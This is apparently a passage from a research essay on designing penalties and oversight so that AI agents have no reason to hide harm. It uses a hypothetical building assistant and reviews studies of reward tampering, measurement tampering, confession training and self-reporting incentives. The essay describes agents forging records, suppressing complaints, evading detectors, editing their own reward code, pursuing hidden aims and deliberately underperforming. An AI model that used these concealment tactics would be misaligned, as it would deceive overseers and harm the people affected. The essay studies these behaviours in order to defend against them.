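The choice of default can still lead to disputes. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm according to the formula. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that "no treatment" is the right default here. The causal account has the opposite problem with treatment 1, because it compares the treatment with every available alternative. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die after treatment 1, 16 would have survived with treatment 2. With survival as the default utility, treatment 1 therefore counts as harming those 16, although it left nobody worse off than no treatment would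 have.

### Applying the definitions to the neighbours

In the table, the default action is to do no loud work before nine, and the default utility is a normal night's sleep. The burst pipe case needs a separate default.

| Event | Penalty on complaints | Counterfactual harm | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling wakes a neighbour, who tells nobody | None | Harm | Harm |
| A neighbour who slept well complains about the drilling | Penalty | None | None |
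| Drilling wakes a neighbour five minutes before another crew would have | Penalty if she complains | Five minutes' lost sleep, or all of it with the path-specific version | Harm |
| The assistant ignores a call about a burst pipe | None if she can't report it | Harm only if the default is to pass on such calls | Harm only if she could expect help |

Under both definitions, lost sleep counts as harm even if nobody reports it, and an unfounded complaint does not. If an overseer could apply either definition accurately, the assistant would gain nothing by silencing or charming the neighbours.

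Neither definition determines whether the assistant has a duty to get the caller a plumber. If the default is to leave callers alone, the assistant can ignore the flood without a penalty. If the default is to help everyone in need, it is penalised for every leak in the city that it could have dealt with. The overseer has to decide whom the assistant must help and how, for example by requiring it to pass on urgent calls from people who live beside the site.

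The default utility also works as a threshold. If a normal night's sleep is seven hours and the drilling cuts a neighbour's sleep from nine hours to seven, there is no harm under the causal account, but two hours of lost sleep under the counterfactual formula.

### Nobody observes the alternative

Nobody can observe the same morning both with and without the drilling next door. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes a doctor who rightly prescribes a drug because it helps on average, though nobody can directly verify or falsify an estimate of how that patient would have done without it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a model can produce plausible futures for two actions and still fail if hidden background factors differ between them. For example, an overseer's model might predict that the neighbour would have had a good night without the drill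 only because it also made the night cooler.

Data about groups usually give only a range for the harm an action causes. In the treatment example, a trial would show that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of those given treatment 2 survive. It would not show whether the people with the allergy were the ones who would have recovered anyway. Treatment 2 could therefore harm anywhere from 0 to 20 in every 100 patients, and the figure of ten comes from assuming that the allergy is unrelated to recovery without treatment. Richens and colleagues suggest using the highest possible harm when the model is unknown, which keeps the agent at least as careful as intended. But the two treatments have the same survival rate, so this method would assign both a harm of 20 in every 100 and fail to distinguish between them, which the formula was meant to do.

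Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, faced the same problem with software that helps people identify images by shortlisting possible answers. The software harms a user's performance if she would have been right on her own but is wrong with the shortlist. They could estimate how often this happens from people's unaided answers, but only by assuming that shortening a list which still contains the right answer never turns a correct choice into a wrong one. No experiment can check this assumption for an individual. A weaker assumption, about average success, is testable but gives only a range for how often harm occurs, and the range is often wide. Under the stronger assumption, every system that shortened the list caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a harm limit of 1%.

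Distress is harder still, because the overseer can't observe even the outcome that did happen. If she fits her model to complaints and ratings, people who rarely complain will seem not to mind noise.

The old incentive can then return. Suppose the overseer deducts 10 points per person harmed and estimates the number from complaints. Her model, fitted to earlier jobs, uses a complaint rate of 60% among people who lose sleep, so three complaints imply five sleepless neighbours. If the assistant gives up 8 points to charm the neighbours, and only 10% of them complain, she receives half a complaint on average and the estimate falls to 0.8 sleepless neighbours. Without tampering with any data, the assistant loses about 16 points in total, compared with 20 for quiet work, even though all five neighbours lie awake. A model based on noise readings would avoid this error, but someone would still have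 to learn from people's reports how much distress a given level of noise causes.

### Inferring harm from the agent's behaviour

A capable assistant may predict the neighbours' nights better than the overseer can, so the overseer might try to infer the assistant's own estimate of the harm from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observers can work out only a range for the harm that an agent's model attributes to a decision. This holds even if the agent acts on an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in a familiar environment, and observers can see all the decisions and results. An agent that knew the survival rates for treatment 2 perfectly could have a model in which the treatment harms nobody, or one in which it harms 20 patients in 100. If the agent cared only about survival,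 it would prescribe the treatment equally often in either case.

Predicting what the agent will do in a new environment can be harder. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI has learned the effects of two treatments, and doctors then use it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two possible internal models of the AI fit everything observers have seen, but would lead it to choose opposite treatments for the new patients. If observers know that some part of the environment will change but not how, they can't rule out any decision. Records from several environments, or knowledge of which factors influence which, can narrow the possibilities. An overseer of the building assistant would learn more from jobs with different neighbours, machines and deadlines than from a long record of similar ones.

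## Does a penalty on the state of the world remove the reason to hide?

If an overseer could deduct points for lost sleep itself, the assistant could not reduce its penalty by silencing the neighbours. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* tests a version of this idea by comparing two simulated agents. One learned from reports and came to hide on almost every step, while the other learned from what actually happened to people.

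### An agent that can falsify the record

In the simulation, a few people become thirsty at random and ask for water. The agent has two steps to serve each request, and missing that deadline counts as a lapse. It earns 3 points for bringing clean water to the right person. It can also earn points from a task of its own. A faster version of that task earns an extra point but leaves no time to serve whoever is waiting. The water is sometimes poisoned, and swapping it for clean water takes a step, so even a perfect agent can't prevent about 0.012 harmful events per step.

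The experimenter then added a "hide" action, which earns as much as the fast task, brings nobody water and falsifies what a witness observes. In one version, the witness reports "fine" whatever happened, although the thirsty person stays visible. In the other, the person disappears from view one step before the deadline, so nobody observes the lapse that follows.

Both agents rate each action from 0 to 1 for its effect on the people in the simulation. They may choose only actions rated 0.5 or higher, unless there are none. The agent trained on reports rated hiding at 1.00, and somebody was waiting during about half the steps when it hid. Its reported harm was 0.000 events per step, but its real harm was 0.264, about 22 times the unavoidable level. When the thirsty person could disappear from view, unobserved lapses made up 0.240 of the real harm.

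The agent trained on people's states caused 0.012 harmful events per step, and none of its lapses went unobserved. When hiding would leave a request unserved, the agent rated hiding at 0.20, the grade for a lapse, and did not hide. It could still hide when doing so harmed nobody.

This agent recorded the effects it observed and graded them with a definition of harm that the experimenter had fixed in advance. Nobody had told it what hiding did or given it a rule against hiding. The definition counts a request that disappears without relief as a lapse, so the agent gained nothing by making the thirsty person invisible. An overseer of the building work could copy this rule by assuming that any neighbour who drops out of contact has lost sleep, but she would then penalise the assistant whenever somebody went on holiday. The rule also fails if an agent can fake the relief, as *An Approach to Hinton's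 Mother-Child Proposal* acknowledges. For example, the assistant could send the overseer a forged record of eight hours' good sleep.

This is a single-author preprint about a toy world, with five runs of each agent. The agent trained on states also had a correct model of the ordinary actions and used it to work out their later consequences, so the two agents differed in more than their source of information. The results were much the same whether hiding was available from the start or only after training.

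The experiment also used a veto rather than a penalty. If the agent lost c points for each harm, it would prefer its own task to serving someone whenever the task was worth more than 3 + c points. With a task worth 60 points, any penalty below 57 would be too small to protect the thirsty person. But if the penalty depended on the person's true state, the agent would have no reason to hide the neglect.

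In practice, an overseer might combine direct evidence of harm with reports. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* calculates how many false reports the veto can tolerate. Suppose a share f of the training labels comes from a source that labels everything as fine, with a grade of 1, and the rest correctly grade a lapse at 0.2. The agent's rating of the lapse settles at

(1 − f) × 0.2 + f × 1

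This reaches the permitted level of 0.5 when f is 37.5%. For poisoning, which has a true grade of 0, the limit is 50%. Trained networks matched both limits to within 0.003, though the limits depend on the grades the experimenter chose.

### When the readings may be false

The simulated agent could usually see who was thirsty, but an overseer of building work has to use letters, microphones and telephone calls to infer whether people are sleeping. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can learn when such readings may be false. In its model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward that may differ from it. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

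They first prove that the agent can't learn the true rewards if any kind of corruption is possible. For any world, there is a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption differs so that the readings stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it truly earns 0.9 points per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. An agent's loss is how much less it earns than an agent that knows the true rewards, and the proof implies that no agent can guarantee a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst possible agent. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the false reading is the one for the shower or the one for cakes.

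Designers usually know more than this, so Everitt and colleagues next assume that only a few states give false readings. They compare an agent that maximises its readings with one that treats them only as evidence of the true reward. Both can still do almost as badly as possible. In one set of worlds with 100 states, two of which may give false readings, either agent can end up earning 0.01 points per step when it could have earned 1. The second agent aims for the true reward, but it can observe each state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts an inflated reading.

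An agent can do better if it can also learn about a state without being in it. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true value of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false readings.

| What the agent can observe | Reading in room 1 | Reading in room 2 | Possible true values of rooms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the room it is in | Room 1 is worth 0 | Room 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
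| Both rooms from either room | Room 1 is worth 0 and room 2 is worth 1 | Room 1 is worth 0 and room 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

In the second case, any other pair of values would mean that both rooms gave false readings. More generally, the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a place known to be reliable or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. If up to three places could be corrupt, seven readings are enough, because at least four are correct.

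Everitt and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning meets this condition only when there is no corruption. Watching a person who knows what she wants helps somewhat, but her actions mostly reveal the value of states she could soon reach. They think stories about human conduct are more promising because people can tell them almost anywhere, about any situation. Careful human evaluation in a controlled place such as a laboratory could also work. For the neighbours, the equivalent is an interview over a telephone line that the assistant can't reach.

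Extra telephone lines don't help if the assistant has persuaded a neighbour that the heat kept her awake, because she will give the same wrong answer on every line. The majority vote works only if false readings depend on where the agent takes them, not on what it is asking about. Everitt and colleagues say that handling mistakes in human evaluations probably requires different assumptions.

They also suggest a method that needs no extra data, in which the agent picks at random among all the states with high readings instead of choosing the highest. Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can stay in any state it chooses. The best cut-off is then a reading of about 0.97. At least 32 states reach it, so the agent picks the corrupt one at most about once in 32 and loses no more than about 0.06 points per step on average. But this depends on there being far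 more honest ways than corrupt ways to get a high reading. If the assistant had a dozen ways to hide the noise and only one quiet drill, it would usually end up hiding the noise if it chose at random.

### Detecting false measurements

Even if an overseer has several measurements, an AI system may falsify all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four tests of whether the overseer could still detect this. Each test includes some cases simple enough for her to trust the measurements and others in which they may all be wrong. A language model learns to predict the measurements, including the false ones. To do this well, it may have to represent in its network that tampering has occurred, and the researchers tried to extract that information.

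In the simplest test, short computer programs act on a vault that starts with a diamond inside. Three measurements check how hard the vault's contents are, how shiny they are, and whether a printout of them includes a diamond. In one fake success, a robber has taken the diamond, but all three measurements still pass because a rock just as hard remains and altered code produces the expected results for shine and contents.

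The researchers scored each detection method by how often it ranked a real success above a fake one, so random guessing would score 50%. They compared the methods with simple baselines and, as an upper bound, with a model trained on the true answers.

| What the measurements are meant to confirm | How they can all be wrong | How the detection methods did |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond is still in the vault | Decoys and altered code | Four beat the baselines |
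| An AI in a story made its target profit | The AI forges bank records | Three beat the baselines but stayed far below the ceiling |
| A text meets a certain condition | Unrelated edits give it the same features | Two beat the baselines, and the better one stayed well below the ceiling |
| A computer program is correct | A wrong program passes the listed tests | The baselines did best, but far below the ceiling |

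Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close the four methods came to the ceiling in the diamond test. One of the better methods overall used cases of possible failed tampering, where some measurements indicate success and others don't. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise these cases from the model's internal activity, then used it on cases where every measurement indicated success. An overseer of building work could train a similar classifier on jobs where the assistant forged the noise log but overlooked a neighbour's letter.

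These tests are now mainly of historical interest. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and the researchers built the false measurements into the data instead of letting an AI learn to tamper. A year later, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to tamper. Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattery to altering a checklist, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials.

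Training the model not to flatter users greatly reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic had told the model that it was in training and given it a private place to plan, so the experiment doesn't show how often models tamper in normal use.

### Does hiding count as impact?

An impact measure needs the state of the world as an input. In a gridworld, the program has the exact state. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that relative reachability needs this complete information, which almost no real system provides. They expect attainable utility preservation (AUP) to work better with incomplete information, because an agent may be able to learn from incomplete observations what it could achieve. They offer arguments for these claims but no experiments.

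How much missing information matters depends on who calculates the penalty. If the overseer uses a camera to check for damage, the assistant can hide a cracked ceiling by painting over it. If the assistant calculates the penalty from what it knows, painting over the crack gains it nothing, but the overseer has to trust its calculation.

Even with complete information, the formulas don't treat all kinds of concealment alike. Suppose the assistant deletes the only recording of the drilling. In a world with just two states, recording kept and recording deleted, the assistant can no longer reach the first, so relative reachability gives a deviation of 0.5. AUP also penalises the deletion if one of the auxiliary goals needs the recording.

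Neither formula penalises the assistant for leaving its name off a notice. The assistant can add its name later, so every state remains reachable. Concealment by silence also matches the baseline, because an assistant that did nothing would not have written its name.

The assistant can be penalised for revealing to the neighbours who ordered the work. They can't unlearn it, so if the designer's description of the world includes what people know, the assistant can no longer reach the state in which nobody knows. AUP can also penalise honesty, because telling the neighbours can change how well the assistant could achieve an auxiliary goal. Suppose that goal is to drill at six tomorrow, and the assistant's attainable score for it is 0.9 if it says nothing. If informed neighbours have a 60% chance of stopping the work, telling them reduces the score to 0.36, and the change of 0.54 adds to the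 penalty.

Now suppose a neighbour has already written a letter that will make the overseer stop the drilling. The assistant's attainable score for drilling tomorrow is zero if it does nothing and 0.9 if it puts the letter in a drawer. AUP penalises this increase in ability, but relative reachability doesn't, because it counts only losses and the assistant could still deliver the letter.

| Action | Relative reachability | AUP |
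|---|---|---|
| Delete the only recording | Penalty | Penalty if an auxiliary goal needs the recording |
| Put a neighbour's letter in a drawer | None | Penalty |
| Leave its name off the notice | None | None |
| Tell the neighbours who ordered the work | Penalty if the state includes what people know | Penalty |

The table uses the stepwise baseline. These calculations for invented cases show what the formulas would reward, not what a trained agent would do. They suggest that a designer can't rely on an impact measure to discourage concealment, especially when the assistant conceals something by not mentioning it.

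### Penalising false beliefs

An agent can have reasons to hide harm other than its penalty. Suppose the overseer can measure lost sleep perfectly and deducts 3 points for each neighbour kept awake. Loud drilling loses the assistant 15 points and quiet work loses it 20, so it drills loudly. If the neighbours find out who is responsible, they may have the work stopped, which would lose the assistant another 15 points on average. Keeping its name off the notice prevents this and takes 2 points of effort, for a total loss of 17, which is still less than the 20 for quiet work. The assistant therefore hides to keep the work from being stopped, even though hiding doesn't reduce its penalty for lost sleep.

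The overseer can fix this by raising the deduction above 3.6 points per neighbour, which makes quiet work the best option. When she penalised complaints, no deduction was large enough if the assistant could hide the harm completely. With an accurate measure of harm, a large enough deduction always works as long as the assistant has a harmless option.

She could also penalise the hiding itself. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the term epistemic side effects for changes an agent causes in what others know or believe, and propose that agents avoid harmful ones, such as false beliefs or ignorance. If the assistant lost 1 point for each of the five neighbours it kept ignorant, loud drilling with no name on the notice would lose it 22 points in total, and it would choose quiet work. Such a penalty would also cover true but misleading statements, because it depends on what the neighbour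 ends up believing.

Beliefs are as hard to observe as distress, though some are easier to check. The overseer can ask a neighbour when the drilling will end and compare the answer with the schedule. This works only for facts the overseer knows herself. If only the assistant knows that a quieter drill was available, the overseer can't tell that the neighbour has been misled about it.

She also needs a baseline for beliefs. If she compares what the neighbours know about the work with what they would have known had the assistant said nothing, it loses no points for staying silent. To penalise silence, she has to compare what they know with what they would have known had the assistant put up a proper notice. She therefore has to decide in advance what the notice should say, just as she had to decide which urgent calls the assistant must pass on.

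A penalty for every false belief would be impractical. An assistant that moves a ladder leaves a builder with a false belief about where it is. To avoid losing points, the assistant might announce every small change, and the neighbours could miss the one message about early drilling. It might also reveal private information. For example, if a neighbour is wrong about why the woman next door's flat is empty, the assistant might tell him that she is in hospital. The overseer could limit the penalty to beliefs that affect people's important choices, but she would have to specify those choices.

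The assistant would also need to predict what each neighbour believes and how its actions would change those beliefs. It could use the same predictions to work out which neighbours would accept that the heat had kept them awake.

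## How can reports stay honest when they have consequences?

An overseer who wants to penalise lost sleep or false beliefs has to rely mostly on what people and the agent tell her. Demanding accuracy won't make their reports accurate, but she can weaken their reasons for hiding the truth without giving up penalties altogether.

### Scoring the report separately from the work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of training a language model with two separate scores:

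1. The model answers a request, and the usual scores reward the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A further instruction asks the model for a "confession" about that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
4. A separate program scores the confession for honesty alone. Nothing in the confession changes the score for the answer.

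Under this method, the building assistant could admit that it left the early starts out of its progress report and still keep every point it earned for that report. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained from the misdeed.

OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking in this way, then gave it tasks designed to make it cheat, scheme, break instructions and invent facts. Averaged across the tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This seems to be a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in about one in nine of them. OpenAI attributes almost all of these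 failures to genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Even an honest assistant can therefore leave harm unreported, because it can't confess to harm it doesn't know about.

A model could also learn to fool the program that scores its confessions. OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. Its answers got worse but scored higher. Yet its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted to nearly all its failures.

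Barak and colleagues attribute this to how easy each task is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. To confess, it only has to show how it tricked the tests. If the judge accepts that account more than half the time but accepts a false denial only half the time, the model earns more by confessing honestly.

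The argument is weaker for harm that is hard to explain or detect. If a judge accepts "nothing went wrong" in 95% of cases but understands a complicated admission in only 90%, denial scores better. The assistant might also confess to a trivial fault, such as an overlong report, and leave out the drilling. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask without revealing problems nobody thought to ask about. In a newer training run, confessions improved on most tests but seemed to get worse on one about deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

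### When the deed goes unpunished

Confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it, as OpenAI says. An overseer who reads that the assistant set up a false complaints address can close the address and warn the neighbours. If she also deducts points for what it confessed, she gives it a reason to leave such things out of its next confession.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) shows another way penalties based on self-reports can go wrong. In one experiment, models that wrote code lost points when a detector based on self-reports indicated cheating. Late in training, only 1.6% of the solutions that passed their tests involved cheating, but the models also produced fewer honest solutions because some stopped giving any solution. The detector may have wrongly penalised honest code by more than the models could earn by passing the tests. A detector refitted with more complete labels did not cause the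 same decline, which fits this explanation. The models that stopped giving solutions escaped the penalty by not doing the work, which is closer to avoidance than to concealment.

Leaving admissions of failure out of the score doesn't ensure honesty either. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had learned to admit failure at arithmetic puzzles, then trained it with rewards for correct answers only. They repeated the training 20 times. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average share fell only slightly, from 68% before training to 63% after it, so the training did not consistently teach models to hide failure, but how honest each model became depended largely on chance.

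Part of the cause may be that training penalises everything the model wrote in a failed attempt, including the sentence admitting the failure. When Feng and colleagues exempted that sentence from the penalty in a pilot with three pairs of training runs, the share of failures admitted rose by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger experiments did not show that the exemption made the runs more consistent. The runs did become more consistent when training discouraged the model from drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts, but the smallest models then solved fewer puzzles.

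### Teaching models to admit hidden aims

Developers can also train models directly on examples of admission. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 770 short exchanges. In half of them, the model gave a false answer to a school-level question and then, when asked, admitted that it was false. In the other half, it answered correctly and said so.

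Li and colleagues then gave the model longer tasks with a secret aim and told it to keep the aim confidential. In one task, the model organised a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret aim, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. False admissions occurred in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

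The trained model still carried out its secret aims as often as before. It also revealed less when asked about harm than when asked about hidden objectives, partly because some of the aims, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were not obviously harmful. An overseer might therefore learn more by asking the building assistant what it was trying to do than by asking whether it hurt anyone. Li and colleagues caution that they wrote the secret aims into the model's instructions, and that an aim acquired in training might be harder for a model to describe.

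Training can also make models confess less often, as *AuditBench* (2026) found when it gave models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained them to resist questioning. Confession training alters the same network that carries out the model's tasks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead stores an honest "persona" in an add-on to the network that is switched off while the main model works, so training the add-on can't change how the main model behaves.

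### Charging less for harm the agent volunteers

An overseer who wants admissions to have some cost can charge less for harm that the agent reports than for harm she discovers. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out how large the discount has to be. A violator who cares only about the average outcome will report if

reduced fine ≤ chance of being caught × full fine

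Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection. A violator who keeps quiet faces an expected fine of $100, so charging $99 to those who report themselves is enough to encourage reporting and barely weakens deterrence. The authority doesn't have to find the violators who come forward, and cleanup of a toxic leak can start sooner.

The building assistant can also hide the noise, so the reduced charge must be no more than the smallest total it could incur by drilling loudly and not reporting it. The table uses the earlier figures for the five neighbours, without and with the overseer's random phone calls.

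| What the assistant does | Total at 10 points per complaint, no calls | Total at 20 points per complaint, 10% chance of a call to each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Drills and does nothing else | 30 | 64 |
| Drills and hides it partly | 13 | 27 |
| Drills and hides it completely | 16 | 26 |
| Works quietly | 20 | 20 |
| Drills and reports itself | The reduced charge | The reduced charge |

When no neighbour calls, the assistant reports itself only if the charge is at most 13 points, or 2.6 for each sleepless neighbour. If the overseer ignored the possibility of hiding and charged 30 points, the average penalty for three complaints, the assistant would hide the noise instead. At 13 points it still drills, because working quietly would lose it 20 points, so all five neighbours lie awake on the first morning. But the overseer then knows about the noise and can move the start time before the second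 morning.

The assistant also saves the 8 points it would have used on hiding. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, identifies this as a separate advantage of rewarding self-reports, since violators who report don't use resources to escape detection.

With calls, the overseer can get prevention as well as honesty. Suppose she deducts 25 points for a full admission, which is 5 for each neighbour. If the assistant would lose only 20 points by working quietly, it works quietly. On an urgent job where working quietly would lose it 40, it drills and reports itself, losing 25 points, because hiding the drilling would lose it at least 26.

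She has to limit the discount in two ways. It should apply only to admissions made before anyone complains, since otherwise the assistant can wait to see whether it gets caught. She should also still call the other neighbours after the assistant admits to waking one. If she didn't, the assistant could admit to waking one neighbour and lose 5 points, then hide the other four and lose 16, for a total of 21. If she does call the other four, the assistant loses 29 points with that plan, and full admission is better.

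A very low penalty would encourage reports but weaken deterrence. If an assistant would lose 5 points for the whole job by drilling and reporting it, but 10 by working quietly, it would drill, report itself and do the same the next day.

### Scoring an action the agent did not take

A discount changes how much the agent gains by influencing its feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tries to remove that gain. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently using the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer how much she approves of the other. Training then uses her answer only to raise or lower the probability of the action she judged.

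In a simplified example, an assistant chooses equally often between quiet work, which deserves 1 point, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 points to whatever score the overseer records at that step.

| Action scored | Average score in ordinary training | Average score with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet work | 1 | 1 + half of 10 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + half of 10 = 5 |

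In ordinary training, tampering raises its own score, so the assistant learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, tampering raises the scores of both actions equally, so quiet work still scores one point higher.

The researchers tested this in *REALab*, a simulated world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built to make tampering physically possible. The agent collects apples in a set of rooms. Its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push the blocks. The table compares agents that are all based on the same learning algorithm.

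| How the agent was trained | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty for detected tampering failed, as such penalties often do, because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector had worked well on an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

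Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval. Approval already takes account of an action's later effects, so the agent had no reason to set up future chances to tamper. Decoupling then roughly halved the remaining tampering. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent whose rewards could not be altered. The experiments used small networks in one game, with two training runs for each result, and are now mainly of historical interest.

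The simulated overseer's approval came from a program that had learned the true rewards. A human overseer would have to judge each proposed action in advance, including its long-term effects. If only the assistant knows that the walls are thin, the overseer may approve of a plan that keeps everyone awake.

The method's guarantee also requires tampering to shift every score by the same amount. An assistant that put the overseer in a generous mood would gain nothing, because she would score all its plans higher by the same amount. But if it persuaded her that early drilling is harmless, only the score for early drilling would rise. If the 10 points in the example were added only when she scored tampering, tampering would average 5 points and quiet work 1, so the assistant would learn to tamper.

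### Protecting people who report

Pilots and air traffic controllers often know about dangerous mistakes, including their own, that no instrument recorded. In the United States they can report them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA can't punish the people who report, and its analysts look for hazards rather than someone to blame. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. If the FAA hears of a violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty for someone who reported it promptly, provided that the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident.

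In what aviation safety specialists call a just culture, an organisation doesn't punish people for honest mistakes but still holds them responsible for recklessness and deliberate violations. After Denmark introduced confidential and largely penalty-free reporting in 2001, reports from its air traffic controllers rose sharply. The increase suggests controllers became more willing to report, though it doesn't show that flying became safer.

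An overseer who protects reporters has to stop treating a low number of reports as success. If 100 people suffer harm and 10% report it, she receives 10 reports. If better working methods cut the number harmed to 60 and better protection raises the reporting rate to 50%, she receives 30. Penalising the assistant for the increase would give it a reason to undo the protection.

The neighbours can be protected by sending their letters to an address the assistant can't read and giving the assistant only a general summary. Random inspections also help, because they hide whether anyone complained.

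The main worry about protecting reports from penalties is that nobody answers for the harm. A person hurt by a mistake may want more than an assurance that others will learn from it, and someone has to decide whether the harm came from a mistake or from recklessness. This is even harder to decide for an AI agent, because its intentions are hard to establish. An assistant could also report frankly every morning that it had drilled at six, and still drill at six the next day. The overseer could protect the assistant's first report of a problem and penalise repetitions that the assistant could have prevented.

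AI companies face a similar choice about their own incidents. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI now aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a closer look within 12. Complicated cases follow a slower track. The scheme is voluntary, and a member of OpenAI's alignment team said no formal industry standard exists. A company that publishes its incidents attracts bad publicity, which a competitor can avoid by publishing nothing.

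### Asking people who did not complain

The overseer can rely less on people coming forward by choosing whom to ask. Suppose she stops penalising the assistant for complaints and uses them only to help people. After each job, she phones each neighbour with 10% probability, whether or not they complained, and deducts 100 points for each bad night she finds. The assistant then loses an average of 10 points for each sleepless neighbour, the same as under a direct penalty for each person harmed, so its best option is to work quietly.

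She does this even though she hears about only a tenth of the bad nights. The assistant gains nothing by losing letters or scaring people out of writing them, as long as it can't predict the calls or affect what people say on them.

The drawback is that the penalty for any single job depends mostly on luck. With five sleepless neighbours, there is a 59% chance that she calls none of them and the assistant loses nothing. An agent that learns from thousands of jobs can still learn the average penalty, but it learns little from one bad job. She could instead call half the neighbours and deduct 20 points for each bad night. The average penalty would be the same and luck would matter much less, but she would have to make five times as many calls.

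She can make fewer calls by accepting full admissions and checking only the rest, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model, where the authority doesn't examine violators who report themselves. The same checks show how far to trust an agent's confessions. If she checks 100 randomly chosen jobs on which the assistant confessed to nothing and finds no harm, up to about 3% of such jobs could still involve hidden harm.

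Who she can call matters as much as how many people she calls. If the assistant supplies the list of neighbours, it might leave out the angriest, so she should get the list from somewhere else. If people who slept badly are also less likely to answer the phone, she will underestimate the harm. To check the tenants' adviser, she would have to sample from everyone who asked it for help, including those it turned away.

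### Which responses remain

The table matches each measure to the four ways in which an agent can reduce its penalty without reducing harm.

| Measure | Withholding information | Discouraging complaints | Avoiding people | Changing reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for confessions | Makes an honest account worthwhile | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it if the agent recognises it |
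| Lower charge for volunteered harm | Makes admission cheaper than hiding | Removes the gain once the agent has reported | Leaves it open | Removes the gain once the agent has reported |
| Decoupled approval | Leaves it open if the overseer can't foresee the harm | Works if it raises all scores equally | Works if she disapproves of the refusal | Fails if it makes particular harms look acceptable |
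| Protection for reporters | Lets other people supply what the agent left out | Makes threats less effective | Helps if people report being refused | Leaves it open |
| Random follow-up | Removes most of the gain | Removes most of the gain | Works if she samples people the agent refused | Leaves it open if people's answers have changed too |

Avoidance remains possible under several of these measures because an agent that turns someone away may have no harm of its own to confess.

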